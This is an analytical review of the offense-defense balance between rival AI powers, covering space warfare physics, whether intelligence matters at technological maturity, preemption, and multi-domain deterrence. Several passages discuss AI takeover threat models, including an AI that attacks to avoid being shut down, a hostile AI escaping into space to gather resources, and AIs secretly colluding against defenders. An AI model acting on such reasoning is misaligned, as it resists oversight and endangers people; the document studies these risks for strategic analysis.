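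The review points out that ships can brake without fuel by using a magnetic sail, which drags against the thin gas in space. Millidge anticipates this and argues that any braking ship would be easy to spot, because its kinetic energy has to go somewhere. This argument is strong for large fleets but weaker for small probes. A 1,000-tonne ship that slows down from 0.1c over 1,000 years gives off about 14 gigawatts on average, the output of a dozen large power stations. A one-tonne probe slowing at the same rate gives off 14 megawatts, which could be very hard to notice among a galaxy's stars.

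Small probes might be enough if they can copy themselves. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* considers them the best intergalactic weapon because they use the target's materials and energy. In its example, a million probes that each make ten copies every 5,000 years become 10¹⁷ probes in 55,000 years. The paper concludes that the defender must stop every probe, since a single survivor could restart the swarm.

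That conclusion is too strong. These probes take about 1,500 years to double in number, so a defender that already occupies the galaxy has a long time to find and destroy each outbreak. Millidge wants standing forces inside the galaxy to do this, much like an active shield. The probes would also have to work after 25 million years in space. By the same analysis, radiation would flip each bit in an unhardened computer's memory about eight times on average during the trip, so the probes would have to repair themselves continuously. If the repairs were imperfect, copying could produce probes that multiplied but no longer attacked.

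Millidge assumes two equal civilizations, and the review's broadest objection is that this makes the result circular. The assumption is appropriate because the offense-defense balance compares equals, but the result does not show that a small civilization could survive an attack by one with a thousand times its energy.

### The cost of having no fixed targets

Millidge's defender gives up a lot to stay safe. It removes the hydrogen from its stars, spreads it among billions of moving habitats, and treats anything it cannot move as expendable. Millidge also suggests hiding important equipment behind a black hole, but the review correctly points out that a black hole's gravity bends passing light into the region behind it.

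The most productive structures may be the hardest to protect. A swarm of energy collectors around a star stays near that star, whose path an enemy can predict. A structure 1,000 kilometers wide has to move its whole width to avoid a narrow beam. If it accelerates at 0.01 m/s², it can move that far in time only if the attacker is at least two light-hours away. Large, thin mirrors could also be easy to tear apart. If a defender must give up its best sources of energy to protect itself, it loses everything they would have produced.

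Computers present the same problem, since spreading them out slows them down. The defender can't wait for an attack before spreading out, because a laser gives no warning. A defender that stays dispersed for millions of years might fall behind a rival that concentrates, although the rival would then be easier to attack.

### The comparison with nuclear war

Gwern's *Colder Wars* argues that planets are so exposed that preemptive strikes in space are almost certain. The essay compares space war with a nuclear first strike in four ways: attacks can come from every direction, each one is devastating, no defense can stop them, and the victim sees them too late to respond. An attacker might send comets or asteroids from the edge of the victim's solar system, or accelerate a large body from another star.

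An ordinary comet is a poor weapon against a defender that watches the sky. Falling from 30 AU at 20 kilometers per second, it takes about seven years to reach the Earth, and an early push of only 3 centimeters per second would make it miss. To counter this, the essay proposes putting lasers on the asteroid to fight off attempts to deflect it. The attack can succeed even if the defenders defeat these lasers, as long as the asteroid survives until impact. But the essay also acknowledges that a planet's defenders have advantages, including deep shelters and oceans that can absorb waste heat.

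Faster objects favor the attacker much more. A billion tonnes of ice at half the speed of light would carry as much energy as the Sun emits in 36 seconds, so a power that had enclosed its star would have enough energy for many such attacks. Accelerating Neptune's moon Triton to that speed, as the essay's most extreme scenario would require, would take about 25,000 years of the Sun's output. Even slower probes would be dangerous for an unprepared planet. Korhonen estimates that sensors as good as the Hubble Space Telescope's might detect a large fusion-powered probe at 0.12c only 12 to 24 hours before impact. The probe would carry 145 gigatons of energy, more than 20 times the world's nuclear stockpile.

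Korhonen nevertheless expects retaliation to deter attacks between stars. An attacker could hardly be certain that it had destroyed every ship and colony, and survivors would have a reason to strike back. Because weapons take decades or centuries to arrive, the victim would not need forces on constant alert, which removes one of the main dangers of nuclear deterrence. *Colder Wars* similarly proposes hidden fleets that listen for a regular signal from home and attack if it stops.

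Like a pandemic, an asteroid from the victim's own solar system might leave no evidence of who sent it. This is a serious problem if there are many possible attackers, but if there are only two rival AI powers and no one else nearby, the victim would have only one suspect.

### Chain reactions

A weapon that started a chain reaction could avoid the energy limits, because the target or space itself would supply the energy. An attacker might make some stars explode by adding mass to them, but would first have to reach them. The most extreme possibility is vacuum decay, in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state. The change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Physicists do not know whether this can happen or whether anyone could trigger it.

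If someone could trigger vacuum decay, neither shields nor spreading out within the same galaxy would help. The attacker would die too, so the weapon would be useless for conquest, but it could still serve as a threat or appeal to an attacker that did not care about surviving. Sandberg calls vacuum decay a local problem on the largest scale, because distant parts of the universe are moving apart too fast for it to reach them all. Defense could therefore have the advantage against conquest everywhere in space, while a single attacker could still destroy everything within the decay's reach.

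### What carries over to a war on one planet

On Earth, light's travel time barely helps a defender dodge a laser. Light takes about a quarter of a second to travel from a target on the ground to a laser in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometers up, and back. In that time, a vehicle braking as hard as it could would move about 30 centimeters from its expected position, while the beam from a 10-meter mirror would make a spot nearly 9 meters wide. Clouds, smoke, the horizon and solid rock protect targets far better than dodging does. Bad weather limits the lasers now in service, though a more powerful beam might burn through some of it.

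Projectiles close to light speed are not a realistic weapon for a war on Earth. Even at a million times the acceleration of gravity, a launcher would have to be 30 times as long as the distance to the Moon to reach 0.9c. At 1,000 times the acceleration of gravity, a five-kilometer launcher could reach 10 kilometers per second, but matching the energy of a one-megaton nuclear bomb at that speed would take 84,000 tonnes of projectiles. Kinetic weapons on Earth are therefore mainly useful for hitting particular buildings, vehicles or satellites, and nuclear weapons remain far better at destroying cities.

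Satellites in low orbit are especially vulnerable. Objects that meet head-on there collide at about 15 kilometers per second, so a 10-gram bolt hits with the energy of 270 grams of TNT. Inkstick's *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain* argues that constellations of thousands of satellites are shifting the balance in orbit toward defense. That is plausible if the attacker has to destroy them one at a time and each weapon costs more than a satellite. Debris could undo the advantage, since fragments from one collision can cause others at the same altitude.

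Two of Millidge's other arguments also fail on Earth, because an invader can bring in supplies throughout the war and a missile from another continent arrives in about half an hour. His advice to avoid predictable targets still applies. A defender can follow it with launchers and small backups, but the locations of data centers, factories and power plants are as predictable as those of planets in his war.

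Distance could also help one side much more than the other. If one AI power stayed on Earth while its rival spread through the solar system, the rival's ships could dodge all but the most powerful beams, while cities on Earth could not move. Wiblin, who presented Millidge's argument for 80,000 Hours in 2026, thinks people could almost certainly place backups of civilization on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. A power with automated industry might do it much sooner, and whichever side did it first would be far harder to destroy.

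## Whether intelligence can still tip the balance once technology is mature

Intelligence might stop mattering in war once technology is mature, since even the smartest attacker cannot exceed physical limits such as the speed of light. Both sides would have the same designs, and more thought would not produce a better weapon, so physics, resources and position would decide the outcome. An AI power would then have little to fear from a smarter rival of the same size. But if intelligence still matters, even a strong defense could fail against an opponent that plans better.

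### What the argument assumes

Two mature powers have the same AI designs, so neither can be smarter just by having invented a better mind. One side would need more computing power to be smarter, so its advantage would come from having more resources. The main exception is when a power doesn't trust the most capable AI it could build, so it runs a weaker one that it can control.

The assumption that mature technology leaves no better weapon to find is mostly true. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that physics constrains energy production so tightly that people have probably at least considered whatever energy system a superintelligence would build. The assumption is weaker for anything designed to beat a particular opponent. A technologically mature power knows how to build decoys, but it still has to work out which decoy will fool a rival's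 sensors, and there may be far too many possibilities to test in advance.

The weakest assumption is that both sides use their weapons equally well. Each side still has to plan, deceive its opponent, predict its opponent's moves and choose where to strike. In a 10-point example of Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model, a defending force of 5 can stop any attack if it spreads out evenly. But if a clever attacker tricks the defender into leaving two points empty, the attacker can get two units through without a fight.

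The defender can avoid this mistake by keeping its forces in place whatever it hears. Following that rule takes very little intelligence, but it works only if the defender has enough forces to cover every point. With a force of 2, the defender has to leave gaps, so it has more reason to guess where the attack will come, and a smarter attacker can exploit those guesses. Intelligence may therefore matter less once the defender reaches defensive saturation.

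### What chess shows

Chess players all know the same rules and start with the same pieces, yet the better player usually wins. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimates their Elo rating (a measure of playing strength) at about 1100, compared with 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. The rating formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million of winning an even game.

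The value of skill varies from game to game. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) counts about 40 distinct levels of skill in Go, 16 in chess, 8 in checkers and 1 or 2 in poker. Luck has a large effect on each hand of poker, so a better player may need many hands to come out ahead. A war might not last long enough for better planning to make up for bad luck.

In chess, extra pieces can make up for less skill. titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, but only about one in fifty when it started without a rook.

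The chess program Stockfish plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply, which makes it too cautious when it starts behind. Another program, Leela Chess Zero, has versions designed for such handicaps, which look for moves that people tend to answer badly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that one of them, playing without a rook against grandmasters in the world's top 50, won 39 fast games, drew 11 and lost 9. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes another challenge, in which the program started without its queen and its opponents without a knight. Only one challenger, a grandmaster rated over 2700, finished ahead of it, by 20 to 14.

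More time to think helped the human players. Playing without a rook, the chess program performed at a rating of 2909 when its opponents had about three minutes each, but only 2321 when they had 90 minutes and it still moved quickly. An AI power might likewise make up for weaker planning if its defenses gave it time to respond.

Exploiting an opponent's predicted mistakes also carries a risk, because a player who departs from the safest strategy to do so becomes exploitable too, according to a post on the chess site Lichess. The program avoids trading pieces even when this makes its position objectively worse. That works against people, but a nearly perfect player would take advantage of the weaker position.

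### What happens when both sides play almost perfectly

In correspondence chess, players may use computers and spend days on each move, and almost every game between top players is now a draw. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found only one ordinary win among 120 games in the 32nd world championship, after excluding a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of his games. The winner, Jon Edwards, had spent thousands of hours trying in vain to win one game. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) says that strong events now regularly end without a win. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records that in the next championship, which ended in August 2025, 126 games were draws and the other 10 were wins only because a player had died.

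These results support the argument that physics determines the offense-defense balance once technology is mature. Knowing the rules did not make chess players equal, but powerful computers made their results nearly equal. A balanced game seems to allow enough small mistakes that a slightly better player can't force a win.

Small differences in skill matter more when one side starts close to losing. The organizers of the Top Chess Engine Championship use unbalanced openings to avoid too many draws. In its twentieth season, the two finalists had five wins each after 70 games, according to Sadler's *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. The last 30 games used the most unbalanced openings, and Stockfish won nine of them and Leela won three. If war works the same way, a slightly smarter power would gain little against a defense with a large margin but could gain a lot where the physical balance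 was already close.

Intelligence could matter more or less in war than in chess. Chess players take turns, both can see the whole board, and their pieces can't change sides. Real conflicts allow secrets, betrayal and a much wider choice of strategies, all of which favor the more intelligent side, as titotal notes. But resources can also be far more unequal in war than in chess. The less intelligent side can also use AI tools of its own, according to a discussion of conflict between people and AI on the computer science blog Windows on Theory.

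War may also have no equivalent of a draw. A careful defender in chess has a good chance of holding an even position, but a defender would have no such chance in a war where the first strike destroys the other side. The correspondence chess results therefore show that near-perfect play can make skill differences unimportant in a game that favors defense, but we can't infer from them whether war is such a game.

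### Where a weaker mind can be safe

Encryption can protect a secret from a far more intelligent opponent. To read a message encrypted with a 256-bit key, an attacker that knows no shortcut has to search about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. An ordinary computer must use a minimum amount of energy to erase a bit of information. Even at the temperature of deep space, erasing one bit for each key would take the Sun's entire output for about 300 billion billion years. Greater intelligence would not help the attacker with this search unless the attacker used it to find a shortcut.

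Key length matters because each extra bit doubles the attacker's work while adding very little to the defender's. The minimum energy needed to attack a 128-bit key would cost only about $140 million at five cents per kilowatt-hour, which an AI power could easily afford.

Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle use less energy, and quantum computers could search in far fewer steps. The best general quantum method still needs about 2¹²⁸ steps to find a 256-bit key. At a trillion steps a second, one machine would take about 10 billion billion years, and a million machines sharing the work would be only about a thousand times faster.

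Someone might still find a shortcut for breaking an encryption method. This is a greater danger before maturity, when one side could keep the shortcut secret. Two mature powers would presumably both know about any practical shortcut, so the defender could choose a method that has none. If no such method existed, the defender could still use one-time pads, which no amount of computing power can break.

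Random choices can also protect a less intelligent side. Suppose a defender hides one missile in a randomly chosen silo out of 100, and the attacker can destroy 10 silos. However intelligent the attacker is, it has a 10 percent chance of hitting the missile, provided that nothing it can observe reveals the right silo. In any two-sided conflict with a finite number of options, where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side has a strategy that guarantees it at least a certain average result, whatever the opponent does. But the less intelligent side may be unable to calculate that strategy for a whole war, and the guaranteed result may still be defeat.

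Hard calculations limit the smarter side too. If every step of a plan has 10 options, an AI with 1,000 times as much computing power can look only three steps further ahead. Better judgment about which options to ignore can help more. An AI that can examine a trillion possibilities can look 12 steps ahead if it considers every option, but 17 steps ahead if it can safely ignore half the options at each step.

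### When the case for preemption depends on intelligence

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* examines the claim that someone must carry out a "pivotal act," a decisive action that stops others from building a dangerous superintelligence. The post, which its author calls half-baked, concludes that the need for preemption depends on whether some form of attack satisfies this condition:

(offense has the advantage OR intelligence outweighs materials) AND the attack is cheap or quiet to prepare

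Denying one part of the condition may not be enough to defeat the argument.

| What turns out to be false | What happens to the case for preemption |
|---|---|
| Only that offense has the advantage | It survives, because a smarter attacker could still win |
| Only that intelligence outweighs materials | It survives, because offense would still have the advantage |
| Both of these | It becomes much weaker, though a smarter AI could build up resources and attack later |
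| Only that the attack is cheap or quiet to prepare | It becomes weaker, because other powers might detect the preparations and enforce a ban |

If physics and resources, rather than intelligence, decide conflicts once technology is mature, the case for preemption depends on whether offense has the advantage. The dispute about intelligence therefore matters most for preemption if defense is otherwise stronger.

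The possibility of a ban is less reassuring between AI powers. In the post's example, only about nine states have acquired nuclear weapons, because they require scarce uranium and difficult processing. Automated industry could make a similar program cheap for an AI power, and there might be no higher authority to enforce a ban.

According to the post, its condition probably holds, mainly because an attacker can choose any method of attack. If even one method favors offense, a smart attacker will use it. A reader objected that Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still failed to defeat it. Germany's submarines likewise did great damage to Allied shipping in the First World War, but Germany still lost. The post's response is that most aggressors want to take territory or property rather than annihilate their victims, and that total war might be more common between AI systems.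 Its argument is therefore stronger for wars of annihilation than for wars of conquest.

The post adds that until technology matures, each new generation of AI could discover weapons that give offense the advantage, even if defense has it now. It also suggests that superintelligences might predict a long series of weapons and countermeasures before building any of them. For example, they would not build nuclear submarines if they could foresee the sonar that would find them. Powers that could plan this far ahead might skip some of the dangerous stages before maturity, although they might still need experiments to learn which devices would work.

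Once both powers have mature technology, neither can prevent the other from developing superintelligence, and preemption means striking first. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an AI that faces a 1 percent chance of being shut down by people at each step and values each step 1 percent less than the one before. If the first step is worth 1 unit, the AI's future is worth 100 units without the threat of shutdown and about 50 with it. In this simple version, if a failed attack means destruction, an AI that cares only about surviving gains from attacking when its chance of success is better than even. A strong defense could lower that chance enough to remove the incentive to attack.

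Even planning for preemption may be harmful. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the case for forcibly shutting down other AI projects is flawed and damages the institutions that believe it.

### What North Korea's deterrent shows

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* assumes that weapons "at the limit of intelligence" favor offense. It uses North Korea to show how such weapons can protect a weaker side. The United States has overwhelming conventional superiority and might win a nuclear war, but the damage would be too great for it to try to remove North Korea's government.

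The example shows that destruction can require few resources relative to what it threatens, but it does not show this about conquest, because North Korea cannot use its bombs to occupy or govern the United States. The bombs make conquest harder by protecting a government that a stronger enemy might otherwise overthrow. In a reply, one reader similarly argues that a handful of people may be able to harm the strongest powers but will never be able to defeat them.

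North Korea is also weak evidence about the limit of intelligence, since its weapons rely on physics that scientists understood in the 1940s. If anything, the case supports the view that physics can outweigh intelligence. The United States has far more scientists and money, but it still has no defense it trusts enough to ignore the threat.

The post also claims that defensive spending must grow exponentially as threats and attackers multiply, because defenders must prepare for every threat, while offensive spending grows only linearly. But if each threat needs its own defense and each defense costs the same, defensive spending also grows linearly with the number of threats. It would be lower if some defenses, such as respirators, worked against many threats. The post itself names cryptography as a case where defense has the advantage, so its claim about mature weapons cannot apply to every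 form of attack.

### How to tell which view is right

Researchers could test the two views in simulated wars. They would give two AI commanders of unequal ability the same weapons and complete information about how those weapons work, then measure how much extra force the weaker commander needs to win half the time. They would repeat the test several times, giving both commanders much more computing power each time. If the weaker commander needed twice the force at first, then 20 percent more, then 2 percent more, that would suggest that physics and resources decide the outcome once technology is mature. If it still needed twice the force however capable both commanders became, intelligence would still matter at maturity.

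Chess handicap games already show part of this pattern. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is around international master level, perhaps 600 at his own level when he gives the handicap to a student, and about 50 among eight-year-olds. Extra material therefore seems to matter more as players improve. But chess players have only one board to watch, so the simulated wars would also need hidden forces, false information and several places to attack at once.

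## How the separate balances combine for rival AI powers

An attacker can choose where to attack. A rival AI power might use cyberattacks, disease, drones, missiles or persuasion, so a defender that is strong in most of these domains can still lose in the one it neglected. Suppose a power has a 95 percent chance of holding out in each of five domains, and defeat in any one would destroy it. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of holding out in all five is

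0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If a power has a 95 percent chance of successfully defending itself in each of five domains, and its defenses fail independently, it has about a 77 percent chance of succeeding in all five. To raise that to 95 percent, it would need about 99 percent in every domain. Without independence, the original overall chance could range from 75 percent, if no two defenses ever failed at once, to 95 percent, if they always failed together.

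*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a report for the Existential Risk Observatory by otto.barten and Martin (2025), states a "single domain theorem": if offense can win in one domain that is sufficient for a takeover, the whole defense fails. This is true almost by definition, but it is hard to determine which domains are sufficient.

The report's proposed remedy is the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect layers of defense each stop some of the attacks that the others miss. In the example, a second layer that independently stopped 80 percent of the attacks that got through the first would cut the risk in each domain from 5 percent to 1 percent. The chance of holding out in all five domains would rise to 95 percent. But if one domain had no second layer, a well-informed attacker would concentrate on it.

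### When one defeat is not fatal

A power is much safer if it can survive a defeat in one domain.

| What destroys the defender | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|
| Defeat in any one domain | 77% |
| Defeat in any two domains | 98% |
| Defeat in cyber alone, or in any two of the others | 94% |

The last row matters because a cyberattack could switch off the other defenses. In *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, lists three conditions for surviving a combined attack by a hostile AI. Local authorities that the AI does not control must run physical security, the AI must be unable to hack their defenses, and it must not have persuaded people that they don't need to defend themselves. If any condition fails, even excellent air filters and drone defenses may not help.

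A defender may also be able to punish an attack in one domain by retaliating in another. A power with well-hidden missiles could deter a biological attack even if its defenses against disease were poor. To attack safely, its rival would have to both succeed with the disease and stop the missiles. If the rival had an independent 5 percent chance of doing each, its chance of doing both would be 0.25 percent.

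Deterrence can work even when the defense is far from perfect. Suppose an attacker has a 23 percent chance of winning, and the victim can punish it if it fails. The attack has a negative expected value if the attacker's loss from punishment would exceed 0.23/0.77, or about 30 percent, of what it would gain by winning. Buterin similarly argues that an AI that already holds a powerful position could be discouraged from attacking by a high probability that its attack would partly fail. The argument is weaker for an AI that expects its developers to shut it down. As otto.barten and Martin point out, such an AI might gamble on an attack that will probably fail.

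### Which side gets there first

Even the strongest possible defense is useless to a power that an enemy destroys before the defense is built. If the transition to mature technology takes ten years, with a 5 percent chance of a decisive attack each year, a power has only about a 60 percent chance of surviving it. The transition could therefore matter more than the final offense-defense balance.

New weapons may arrive before the defenses against them, just as vaccines lag behind new diseases and patches behind newly found software flaws. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) adds that power grids and water systems can run unpatched software for years, either because operators can't interrupt service or because the developer has gone out of business.

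One side may also reach maturity before the other, and analysts disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a hostile AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, his comments on Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo (2025) says that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would probably lose. Tom Davidson replied there that six months seems tolerable, because building physical infrastructure on a large scale takes years.

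Much of this disagreement may be about how fast industry would grow, since a lead matters more when production doubles faster, as it would with replicators. A side with a six-month lead could overcome a 3:1 balance through quantity alone only if its industry doubled at least every 3.8 months. But Kokotajlo also worries about quality, since the leader might think of a strategy the other side had missed or sabotage the other side's countermeasures.

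A lead can also grow. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially (at the same rate, presumably), the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls further ahead. For example, suppose each power's growth rate is proportional to its size, so that

dx/dt = x² and x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

If one power starts at 1.1 and the other at 1, the leader is 10 percent larger at first, 22 percent larger at t = 0.5, and 11 times as large at t = 0.9. Physical limits would eventually stop this kind of growth, but perhaps too late for the smaller power. Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies one side's computing power by 100.

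### How growth overwhelms a favorable ratio

A defender with a fixed budget can lose even if no new weapon appears. Suppose the balance is 3:1 in its favor and both sides start with equal resources. If the attacker's resources double every year while the defender's stay the same, the attacker has twice as much after one year, which isn't enough, and four times as much after two, which is more than enough. The two sides are evenly matched after

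log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 years

The next table shows how long other balances would protect the defender.

| Balance | Defender's resources stay fixed | Defender's resources double every two years | Defender's resources double every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | Indefinitely |
| 10:1 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | Indefinitely |
| 100:1 | 6.6 years | 13.3 years | Indefinitely |

Making defense ten times as cost-effective gains a defender with a fixed budget only 3.3 more years. A defender that keeps up with the attacker's growth is protected for as long as the ratio holds. The main exception is a defender that has reached defensive saturation, because an attacker could not get through with any amount of extra force.

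Once technology matures, growth depends on access to matter and energy. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI* considers a world with several superintelligent AIs, in which the defensive ones obey people who choose not to expand into space. If a hostile AI escapes into space and gathers enough resources there, it could attack with a giant laser or a redirected asteroid. The essay concludes that defenders must control enough resources to defeat any weapon an enemy could build from the rest.

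A fixed balance determines what share of resources a defender needs to be safe. At 3:1, the defender needs more than a quarter of all available resources. At 1:1 it needs more than half, and at 1:3 more than three-quarters. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. If energy were the only resource that mattered, a power confined to the Earth would need a balance of more than two billion to one to be safe from a rival that had captured the rest of that output.

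The hostile AI would first have to survive long enough to capture that energy. A reader objected that a wide, thin laser in space would be fragile, and that a projectile from Earth might wreck it for far less than it cost to build, so the reader expected the Earth-based side to win early conflicts. The reply was that an AI could gather its resources farther from Earth. The defender would then need to detect the construction and reach it in time, which it could hardly do without a presence in space.

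The essay argues similarly that defenders must discover enough science to withstand any weapon that someone could build from science the defenders have not discovered. Mature powers would already meet this condition, since they would have nothing important left to discover. The essay describes itself as a quick draft based on a few hours' thought, so its argument is worth considering but is not a research finding.

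### How analysts judge the overall balance

Otto.barten and Martin conclude that the overall balance is uncertain. They rate biology as strongly favoring offense today and cyber as moderately favoring it. They think the balance is unclear in persuasion and depends on the circumstances in physical defense. They call these ratings speculative and support them mainly with arguments rather than measurements. They also argue that a defensive AI has to obey the law while a hostile one does not. Having to obey the law could seriously handicap a company or a police force, but it would matter much less to an AI power that makes its own laws.

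Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure, but that the ease of attack could keep the peace between major powers for a time. If one state tried to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with espionage and covert tampering, then move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supplies, and finally to missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that no state would try to build such an AI because every state would expect this response. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

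This kind of deterrence works only if data centers stay vulnerable. The paper argues that burying one would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that spies and hackers could still reach it. Those estimates assume today's construction methods, and automated industry might make burial much cheaper. The paper doesn't predict that the standoff will last for decades, so its argument covers the approach to superintelligence and doesn't show which side would win once several powers had it.

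Buterin is more optimistic about defense. He expects cybersecurity to favor defenders strongly in the end, because developers could use AI to find flaws in their software before releasing it. He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, quick detection of infections by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5. Together, these would reduce it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. The three factors are rough guesses, and he calls his arguments speculative. He considers defense unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

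Kokotajlo thinks offense generally beats defense where AI is concerned. Another commenter, Abram Demski, objected that Buterin's defenses would themselves come from AI. If the best AIs all belonged to one hostile coalition, they could fail to build the defenses that would stop them, or build them poorly. This would be less of a problem between AI powers that really were rivals, unless their AIs secretly cooperated.

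All these judgments rest on very little evidence. Only a few works address the question explicitly, and several of them are blog posts or comments. The polls are informal, including one on Twitter that had 30 votes when its organizer reported that offense was ahead. None of these analysts gives a forecast of the overall balance that anyone has been able to test. Their disagreement is a good reason for uncertainty, but we would learn almost nothing about which side is right by counting how many analysts favor each.

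### The case for building defenses first

Buterin's program, d/acc, aims to change the balance rather than predict it. *d/acc* (2025) proposes speeding up technologies for physical, biological, cyber and information defense without giving more power to central authorities. Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves, partly because a powerful AI could take over a system of universal surveillance and use it to attack.

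The objection he found most compelling is that there may not be time. If superintelligence is only a few years away, society also has to slow down the dangerous technologies. He would first make both the people responsible for an AI and the owners of any equipment it takes over legally liable for the harm it causes. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips could require weekly approval from three international bodies, and would all stop working if any of the three refused. He acknowledges that liability would not restrain militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a catastrophe.

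Kokotajlo accepts that protecting potential victims is better when it is possible, but thinks it often isn't. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armor. He would prefer international control of the development of the most powerful AI.

A different objection is that better defenses can make war more likely. The standard example is missile defense. Suppose two powers have 1,000 nuclear warheads each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. One builds a shield that can stop 100 warheads. If its rival strikes first, 900 warheads get through, so the shield is nearly useless. If the shield's owner strikes first, its rival has only 100 warheads left, and the shield stops them all. The rival therefore has reason to build more warheads, or to attack before the shield is ready.

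The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in a 1972 treaty for this reason. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend similar agreements not to fortify the largest data centers, since even a rumor of it could make rivals fear a bid for dominance. The Course Correct likewise calls anti-ballistic missiles destabilizing and warns of a "cult of the defensive," a belief that innovation can keep the peace with little help from diplomacy. It still supports some defensive technology, especially in biology, if people plan carefully for how rivals will react.

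One reply is that the danger comes from partial or one-sided protection. If both powers had shields that could stop all 1,000 warheads, neither could destroy the other with missiles, whoever fired first. But they would first have to get through a period of unequal protection, as with defenses against disease.

Buterin responds by favoring defenses that protect people without threatening anyone else. Cleaner air and verified software do not stop a rival's nuclear retaliation, so they fit this description much better than missile shields. But they could still be destabilizing if the rival relied on pathogens or cyberattacks for deterrence.
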